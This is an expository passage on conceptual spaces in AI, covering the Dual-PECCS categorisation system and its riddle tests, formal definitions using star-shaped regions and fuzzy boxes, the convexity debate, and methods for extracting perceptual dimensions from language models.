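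The conceptual space includes domains for size, shape, colour, location, feeding and movement. The lion's entry gives its size as 70 by 120 by 200 and places it in a savanna with a temperature of 40 degrees. Some scales are rather arbitrary. For example, ways of moving are numbered from 1 for swimming to 8 for flying, with running at 5, so running counts as closer to flying than to swimming. In addition to the usual distances, Lieto and colleagues describe cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Applied to size, it would treat a lion as identical to an animal with the same proportions but a tenth of its length, width and height.

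The ontology is OpenCyc, which has more than 230,000 concepts. Following the dual process theory of reasoning, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, rule-based thinking, the program searches the conceptual space first and then checks the result by logic:

1. It converts the description into values on the relevant dimensions and ignores all dimensions that the description doesn't mention.
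2. It compares these values with the stored exemplars. If the nearest one is closer than a fixed threshold, the program selects it without looking at the prototypes.
3. Otherwise it also compares the description with the prototypes and selects whichever representation is nearest. In a tie, the exemplar wins.
4. It checks whether the selected concept is consistent with the description according to the ontology. If so, it returns the answer.
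5. If not, it excludes that concept and repeats the search, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. If every attempt fails, it classifies the description using the ontology alone.

For "the big carnivore with white fur and black stripes", the white tiger is the nearest exemplar, and the ontology confirms that a tiger is a carnivore. For "the very big fish that eats plankton", the search first finds the whale, which the ontology rejects because whales are mammals. The next candidate, the whale shark, passes. The program returns both "whale" and "whale shark" because it always keeps its first result alongside the checked answer. This is sensible, since someone who describes a very big fish may well be thinking of a whale.

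### Riddles for people and programs

Lieto and colleagues tested the system on 112 riddles of this kind, written by a team of neuropsychologists, linguists and philosophers. Half were meant to evoke a prototype and half an exemplar. The expected answers came from two experiments. In the first, 30 volunteers heard or read definitions and named the concept aloud as quickly as they could. In the second, ten doctoral students and postdocs first learned some exemplars, such as a Siberian and a Malaysian tiger, and then named both the concept and the representation that each riddle brought to mind.

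When the researchers encoded the riddles by hand, the system found the expected concept for 100 of the 112 (89.3%). When it had to extract the information from the text, it found the expected concept for 87 (77.7%). The researchers also measured how often the system, having found the right concept, chose the expected prototype or exemplar. It did so in 79.0% of cases with hand-encoded riddles and 71.3% with text.

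All 21 of the wrong choices with hand-encoded riddles went in the same direction, an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind. At least 44 and at most 56 of the 100 riddles called for a prototype, so the system got between 38% and 48% of those wrong. For "the animal that eats bananas" it chose the roloway monkey, a particular species, where people thought of monkeys in general. Lieto and colleagues traced the errors to the preference for exemplars, which they had taken from psychological experiments, and suggested that the psychological theory itself needed more work. The cause may be simpler. The system compares only the features that a riddle mentions, so if both the monkey prototype and the roloway monkey eat bananas, they match equally well and the exemplar wins. (The error counts for the run with text are unreliable. The paper lists 62 right choices and 31 wrong ones among 87 answers.)

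Lieto, Radicioni and Rho reported in *A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System Integrating Heterogeneous Proxytypes and the Dual Process* that an earlier version had done better on a smaller set of riddles. The table also includes a later version, described below.

| Architectures | Riddles | Right concept, encoded by hand | Right concept, from text | Right prototype or exemplar, from text |
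|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | 90 | 95.6% | 85.6% | 75.3% |
| ACT-R and CLARION | 112 | 89.3% | 77.7% | 71.3% |
| SOAR and LIDA | 111 | not given | 76.6% | 67.1% |

These percentages probably overstate how well the system would do on new descriptions. Lieto and colleagues designed the dimensions to suit the test material. Their text extraction handled only simple sentences like those in the riddles, and they expected it not to generalise.

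### Four architectures and a comparison with search engines

Lieto, Radicioni and Rho (2015), in *Integrating a Cognitive Framework for Knowledge Representation and Categorization*, connected Dual-PECCS to two cognitive architectures, CLARION and ACT-R. CLARION already divides memory into an implicit and an explicit layer, so they assigned the similarity search to the implicit layer and the ontology to the explicit one. ACT-R has no such division, and they added a new command for retrieving concepts from its memory. They report a single set of evaluation figures for both architectures. The results should be similar in any case, since the same algorithm and knowledge base do the categorising in each. The integration shows that quite different architectures can use Dual-PECCS, but it does not show that using the system makes either a better model of the mind.

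Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems*, added SOAR and LIDA. They had to modify SOAR's core so that it could search by similarity. LIDA sends the result of the fast search to its other modules before the check against the ontology is finished, and can send a correction later. An agent could thus begin to act on the first result, "whale", before the correction, "whale shark", arrives.

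This version also obtained more than half of its conceptual-space knowledge automatically. A program called TTCS looked up words in ConceptNet, the database that the Airbus program also used, and discarded facts about the wrong meaning. For the financial sense of "bank", it kept "branch" and dropped "flight maneuver". It produced 486 usable entries from 593 pairs of words and meanings, and each entry had values for an average of 4.9 of the twelve dimensions. Only four dimensions (colour, environment, feeding and movement) had numerical distances. The others, such as parts and uses, contained lists of labels. Much of the system's success may therefore come from matching labels such as "stripes" and "mane", which a symbolic program could also do.

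Lieto and colleagues compared this version with two search engines and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha on 111 riddles, using the answers of 45 people as the standard. Dual-PECCS found the expected concept for 85 riddles, Google for 74, Bing for 67 and Wolfram Alpha for 3. The researchers checked whether the first ten results from each search engine concerned the right concept. This method favoured the search engines, but Dual-PECCS had a larger advantage because its dimensions were designed for such sentences. Among the riddles each system got right, Google matched the expected prototype or exemplar in 71.6%, Bing in 77.7% and Dual-PECCS in 67.1%.

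### Theories, and language models

People think that a dog made up to look like a raccoon is still a dog, which neither prototypes nor exemplars explain. They seem to rely on a rudimentary theory of biology, in which what an animal is depends on more than its appearance. In *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (2019), Lieto proposed an algorithm, DELTA, that adds this kind of knowledge. After finding the nearest prototype, the program checks how well the description fits the theory for that concept, and a poor fit can overrule the prototype. Lieto planned to represent such theories as Bayesian networks, but he had not yet finished building them into Dual-PECCS.

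The comparison with search engines is now mainly of historical interest, because current language models would probably solve most of these riddles without a hand-designed space or an ontology. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports tests of categorisation by similarity inside such models. On one set of everyday objects, comparison with prototypes gave the right category in 92.4% of cases and comparison with exemplars in 88.6%; on a second set, the figures were 90.9% and 87.5%. The task differed from the riddles, but the results do not support a general preference for exemplars like the one in Dual-PECCS.

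Language models are less reliable about typicality. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian words, the exemplars models produced for a concept matched people's less than 25% of the time. The models also often failed to pick the most typical exemplar when several were about equally available. *LECAT* (2026) separately tests whether a model has memorised the features of a category, can extend them to new cases and can adjust them to the context.

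Lieto has meanwhile turned to what such performance shows about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026), co-authored by Lieto, examines the claims made for CENTAUR, which its developers present as a unified model of human cognition. A correct answer to a riddle doesn't show whether a program reached it as a person would. With Dual-PECCS, one can at least look up which prototype or exemplar the program used, which is how Lieto and colleagues discovered that it favoured exemplars too much.

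## Formal definitions and learned dimensions

Dual-PECCS stores concepts as points, so it doesn't need a boundary for "tiger". Points are enough for finding the nearest match, but a program that combines two concepts, or checks whether every Granny Smith is an apple, needs an exact specification of which points belong to each concept. Gärdenfors's definition does not fully specify this, because he gave no concrete way to write down how the domains of a concept correlate. A programmer also needs dimensions, and the designers of Dual-PECCS and of the Palermo robots chose theirs by hand.

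### Early formalizations

Janet Aisbett and Greg Gibbon published an early and thorough formalization of conceptual spaces in 2001. They defined the space and its links to symbols and networks in general mathematical terms and kept Gärdenfors's convexity requirement. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider the result too abstract to implement. The formalization provides distance and similarity for points and regions, but it does not describe a region by a fixed list of numbers that a computer could store. It also has no operation for combining "green" and "apple" into "green apple".

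John Rickard, later working with Aisbett and Gibbon, started from the correlations instead. For $n$ properties, he represented a concept as an $n\times n$ table of numbers between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.8 for sour and green in the "apple" table means that 80% of sour apples are also green. The diagonal entries hold the salience of each property. To classify a new object, the program makes a similar table for it, in which the entry for each pair of properties is the smaller of the object's two membership values. It then measures how much this table overlaps with each concept's table.

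Aisbett, Rickard and Gibbon (2015), in *Conceptual Spaces and Computing with Words*, a chapter of Zenker and Gärdenfors's volume, report that the method did at least as well as two standard classifiers on datasets about mushrooms and heart disease. They also found practical problems. The overlap is a ratio whose denominator can become very small, and the correlations can swamp the salience values, which for 20 properties are only 20 of the 400 entries. They recommended other ways of scoring an object, such as the weighted power mean:

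$$L=\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i^{\,p}}{\sum_i w_i}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $v_i$ is the object's membership in property $i$ and $w_i$ is the salience of that property. A very large positive $p$ brings the score close to the highest $v_i$, and a very large negative $p$ brings it close to the lowest. The typicality score in the Airbus system uses $p=2$. With equal weights, the system wrongly classified the riveting tool as a drill. If $p$ is negative, a single membership of 0 makes the whole score 0, so the tool's 0 for use would rule out "drill" without any change to the weights. The chapter offers no general method for choosing $p$, and its authors knew of none.

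Bechberger and Kühnberger object that Rickard's table is not geometric. Someone must first divide each domain into named properties, and the table can only record correlations between those properties. With one entry for "sour", it can't record that the sourest apples are also the greenest. Benjamin Adams and Martin Raubal kept the geometry by giving each concept one convex polytope (a flat-sided solid) per domain, with operations for intersection, similarity and combination. Computers handle polytopes efficiently, but each polytope lies within a single domain, so they can't represent correlations between domains.

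### The tall two-year-old

According to Bechberger and Kühnberger, the difficulty comes from combining convexity with the Manhattan distance. Their example is the concept "child" in a space with two domains, age and height. Suppose one child is 2 years old and 0.85 m tall, and another is 12 and 1.60 m tall. With equal weights, the Manhattan distance between them is $10+0.75=10.75$. A two-year-old who is 1.60 m tall would be 0.75 from the first child and 10 from the second. These distances also add up to 10.75, so this point lies between the two children, and a convex region that contains them must also contain it, even though no two-year-old is that tall.

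The same reasoning applies to any two points, so the only convex sets under the Manhattan distance are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, the range of heights is the same at every age. If the domains have several dimensions each, a convex concept still consists of one region per domain, with every combination of points from those regions included, so it can't represent a correlation between domains.

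One could instead use Euclidean distance everywhere, so that a slanted ellipse would be convex and could represent "child" well. Bechberger and Kühnberger rejected this because it would remove the main effect of grouping dimensions into domains, which is to change the distance. They also cited experimental support for using the Manhattan distance between domains, and its better contrast between near and far points in spaces with many dimensions.

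Bechberger and Kühnberger relax convexity and require only that a region be star-shaped, meaning that it has a central part and contains every point between that part and any other point of the region. They build such regions from boxes that all share some overlap, which serves as the prototype. The result is always star-shaped because every point of the region lies in a box that also contains the overlap, and a box contains everything between its points.

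"Child" could consist of a box for ages 0 to 7 and heights 0.5 to 1.2 m, and another for ages 6 to 12 and heights 1.1 to 1.6 m. The tall two-year-old is in neither box, but a newborn 1.2 m tall is still in the first, and smaller boxes would not help much. If the centre is at 6.5 years and 1.15 m, a region that contains an ordinary newborn must also contain everything between that newborn and the centre, including a newborn 1.15 m tall. Star-shaped regions can thus represent a correlation only roughly. Bechberger and Kühnberger present them as an improvement for AI systems. They do not claim that people's concepts are star-shaped, and they knew of no psychological data to support that claim.

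### Requirement or prediction?

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argued that convexity should not be mandatory and that a weaker criterion might replace it. He argued, among other things, that prototypes give a reason to expect star-shaped regions but not convex ones. Gärdenfors agreed with this point in his reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*. But he wrote that he had meant convexity as an empirical hypothesis, never as a requirement, and that it gave the theory most of its testable content. He therefore did not count it as an objection that convexity could be false.

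Hernández Conde had also offered possible counterexamples. One was that the outline of an apple is not convex. Gärdenfors was clearly right to answer that the hypothesis concerns the set of apple shapes in the shape domain, so any shape between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape, whatever its outline. The other was that swans are either black or white, with a gap between. Gärdenfors replied that colour is not among the properties that determine "swan", and that people would call a yellow bird a swan if it resembled one in every other way. This may be true of swans, but the defence is risky, because if a domain stops counting whenever a concept has a gap in it, no gap can ever refute the hypothesis. Gärdenfors also admitted that nobody can test the prediction for shapes directly until someone specifies the dimensions of the shape domain.

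Most arguments for convexity concern properties within one domain, such as colours and smells, and carry over poorly to concepts that span several domains, such as "child" and "apple". Gärdenfors's definition requires a convex region in each domain. "Child" meets this requirement because children's ages and heights each form an unbroken interval. If the concept as a whole must be convex, the tall toddler is a counterexample, provided that the Manhattan distance is the right one. The weaker, domain-by-domain claim may well be true of people, but a programmer can't use it to decide which combinations of age and height to accept.

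### An apple made of three boxes

Bechberger and Kühnberger implemented their definitions in Python and illustrated them with a small space of fruits. The space has three domains, each with one dimension: hue, from 0 for purple to 1 for red; roundness, measured by how much of its bounding circle a fruit fills; and sweetness. "Apple" is the union of three boxes.

| Box | Hue | Roundness | Sweetness |
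|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.35–0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.40–0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.45–0.60 |

The boxes rise in sweetness as the hue moves towards red, so together they represent the correlation between hue and sweetness. All three contain the hues from 0.70 to 0.80 and the sweetness values from 0.45 to 0.50, so the prototype lies in this shared region.

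Since few concepts have sharp edges, membership falls off outside the boxes. If $S$ is the union of the boxes, a point $x$ has the membership

$$\mu(x)=\mu_0\,\max_{y\in S}e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the highest possible membership, normally 1. The formula uses the distance to the nearest point of any box. For "apple", $c$ is 10, and the domain weights are 0.5 for colour, 1.5 for shape and 1 for taste.

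A red, sweet apple with hue 0.95, roundness 0.70 and sweetness 0.58 is inside box 3, so its membership is 1. A green apple with the same roundness and sweetness but a hue of 0.55 is outside all three boxes. It is too sweet for box 1 by 0.08, so its distance from that box is 0.08. It is outside box 2 by 0.10 in hue and 0.03 in sweetness. Differences in hue count half, so the distance is $0.05+0.03=0.08$. It is outside box 3 only in hue, by 0.15, so the distance is 0.075. Box 3 is therefore nearest, and the apple's membership is $e^{-0.75}$, about 0.47. A single box around all three would contain both apples and give each a membership of 1.

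The program can also calculate how far one concept lies inside another, by dividing the size of their intersection by the size of the first, with fuzzy edges included in both sizes. "Granny Smith" lies entirely within box 1, so it is an apple to degree 1. For the rule "apples are red", only colour matters. "Apple" covers hues from 0.50 to 1.00, a length of 0.50, and "red" covers those from 0.90 to 1.00, so the two overlap over a length of 0.10. With $c = 20$, the value for "red", the fuzzy edges add 0.1 to each length, and the rule is true to degree $0.2/0.6$, or one third.

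Bechberger and Kühnberger point out that the same calculation gives values very similar to the entries in Rickard's table. But Rickard counted cases, while this formula measures what share of the region is red. If growers planted only red apples, Rickard's numbers would change, even though the region might stay the same.

### Green apples and purple bananas

To form "green apple", the program intersects the two concepts. If "green" covers hues from 0.50 to 0.60, only box 1 reaches these hues, so the result keeps box 1's sweetness range, from 0.35 to 0.50. Intersecting "apple" with "red" leaves only part of box 3, with sweetness from 0.45 to 0.60. These results imply that green apples tend to be less sweet, although "green" contains no information about taste. With a single enclosing box, both combinations would have the full sweetness range, from 0.35 to 0.60.

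"Purple banana" requires a different operation, because bananas in this space have hues from 0.50 to 0.85. Suppose "purple" covers hues from 0 to 0.10 and fades as quickly as "red" does. The two fuzzy regions meet at a hue of about 0.21, where both memberships are only about 0.11. Intersecting them would produce a banana that is neither purple nor a normal banana colour. Bechberger and Kühnberger instead remove the colour domain from "banana" (an operation they call projection) and intersect what is left with "purple". The result has a purple hue and a banana's shape and taste.

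A program could choose between the two operations by checking the highest membership in the intersection, which is large for "green apple" and small for "purple banana". They don't specify a cut-off. Replacing a domain also discards its correlations with other domains, so a purple banana may have any sweetness that bananas have. Replacement handles the polka-dot zebra better than plain intersection does, because the program can replace the whole domain of coat patterns instead of needing a zebra region that extends to dotted animals.

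Merging concepts works less well. Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest forming "citrus fruit" by merging "lemon", "orange" and similar concepts, but the lemon and orange boxes don't overlap, so their union is not star-shaped. The program fixes this by stretching the boxes until they meet at a midpoint, for which the two researchers suggest the average of the centres. For lemon and orange alone, this midpoint has hue 0.80, roundness 0.725 and sweetness 0.35. It becomes the prototype of "citrus fruit" but also lies on the edge of box 1, so it counts fully as an apple. Categories whose members differ a lot probably need several separate regions, which star-shapedness rules out.

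### From ratings to learned dimensions

Bechberger and Kühnberger chose the numbers in the fruit space themselves, but psychologists usually derive a space from people's judgments. In the standard method, described in *Cheaper Spaces* (Moullec and Douven, 2024), participants rate how similar the items in each pair are, and a technique such as multidimensional scaling places the items so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. This is slow and expensive, since 590 items make 173,755 pairs and each new item requires new ratings. The resulting axes are also unlabelled, because rotating the whole map leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged.

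Some researchers have trained neural networks on human similarity ratings to place new items in a conceptual space, but Moullec and Douven found that these methods still required many resources and generalised poorly beyond their training sets. They proposed taking the similarities from existing semantic vector spaces, some of which approximated human judgments quickly and with few resources. This avoids most of the work of collecting ratings, although someone still has to interpret the axes.

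*Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) proposes learning the axes of a conceptual space from images. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network turns random numbers into images while another learns to distinguish these from real ones. The random numbers usually have no interpretable meaning. A variant called InfoGAN adds a few further inputs, which the second network must recover from the finished image, so each has to make a visible difference. InfoGAN's developers had earlier trained it on handwritten digits, and these inputs came to control which digit appeared, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke.

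Bechberger and Kühnberger wanted to use such inputs as the dimensions of shape. They suggested keeping colour out of these dimensions by training the network on shapes that all have the same colour, or by penalising it for rediscovering dimensions of other domains. The paper describes a plan and a hypothetical example but no experiment.

Other groups worked from existing data. Hadi Banaee, Erik Schaffernicht and Amy Loutfi built conceptual spaces from numerical data to describe the data in words. Joaquín Derrac and Steven Schockaert found directions in learned spaces along which things are ordered by a property, and used such spaces for plausible reasoning. For example, if "master's student" lies between "bachelor's student" and "PhD student", master's students should share whatever the other two groups have in common, such as paying an enrolment fee.

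### Sweetness in a language model

For a long time, text was a poor source of perceptual dimensions because people rarely write down what everyone can see. For example, the phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". Later language models handle such features much better. However, asking a model which of two foods is sweeter gives only a ranking, and asking about every pair takes too long for large sets.

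In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) read the dimensions directly from the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to phrases. A banana's coordinate for sweetness is the inner product of the embeddings of "food item banana" and "a very sweet food", a description of a prototype. If the direction for sweetness were instead derived from examples of sweet foods, and the banana were the only example, the direction might represent yellowness.

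The method did little better than guessing with an unmodified model. On a dataset of people's taste ratings for 590 foods, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters ordered an average of 53.5% of food pairs correctly across six taste dimensions, compared with 50% for guessing. The embeddings of the descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those of the foods, so comparing them was not very informative.

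Kumar and Schockaert's group therefore used GPT-4o to write a training set of 123 properties. Each had seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon for "long river", and four properties that the examples lack, such as "short river". Training the model to move each description closer to the average of its examples raised the accuracy to 72.4%, and adding human ratings of rocks, smells and music raised it to 72.6%. Almost all the improvement came from aligning descriptions with examples, and the 123 properties did not focus on perception, which suggests that the model already had much of the information about taste.

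Because the method gives a number for each food, Kumar and colleagues could also compare degrees of sweetness. The scores had a correlation of 0.752 with people's ratings, so they account for about 57% of the variation in those ratings. The model correctly identified foods that are not sweet at all and nearly all the sweetest ones, but it was less accurate in between. It greatly overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar and underestimated that of cola. The apple boxes in the fruit space are only 0.15 wide in sweetness, so they would probably need more accurate coordinates.

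GPT-4.1, which answered questions about pairs without special training, did slightly worse than the small Llama model on taste, better on rocks and music, and much better on facts and physical properties. Across seven tests of non-perceptual features, it averaged 81.3% against the Llama model's 68.4%, and on height alone it scored 97.0% against 78.3%. A larger model thus often orders items more accurately, while the embedding method provides coordinates and does not require comparing every pair.

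These coordinates don't yet amount to a full conceptual space. The scores for sweetness and sourness have no common scale, and the method doesn't supply weights for combining them into a distance. Kumar and colleagues expected that a space made of their six taste dimensions would predict people's similarity judgments better than the original embeddings, but they had not tested this. Their results are also compatible with the older observation that the individual coordinates of a network's vectors are hard to interpret, because sweetness corresponds to a direction that combines many coordinates, none of which needs a meaning of its own.

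*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses directions in the embedding space to define concepts as regions. A direction with a threshold divides the space in two, with the things that have an attribute on one side. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. For example, "bird" might require feathers, laying eggs and flying, while "eagle" adds hunting and therefore occupies a smaller region inside "bird". Xiong tested the idea on five parts of WordNet, with attributes that GPT-4o supplied, and found evidence that the embeddings reflect such hierarchies.

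Like the perceptron's regions in the Palermo vision system, these regions are convex only because their boundaries are flat, so their convexity is not evidence for Gärdenfors's hypothesis. But the boundaries can be slanted, so unlike Manhattan boxes, the regions can represent correlations between attributes. Combining concepts remains difficult. In Xiong's graded version, a combination gets the lower of the two concepts' scores for each attribute, so "polka-dot zebra" would get the zebra's low score for dots.
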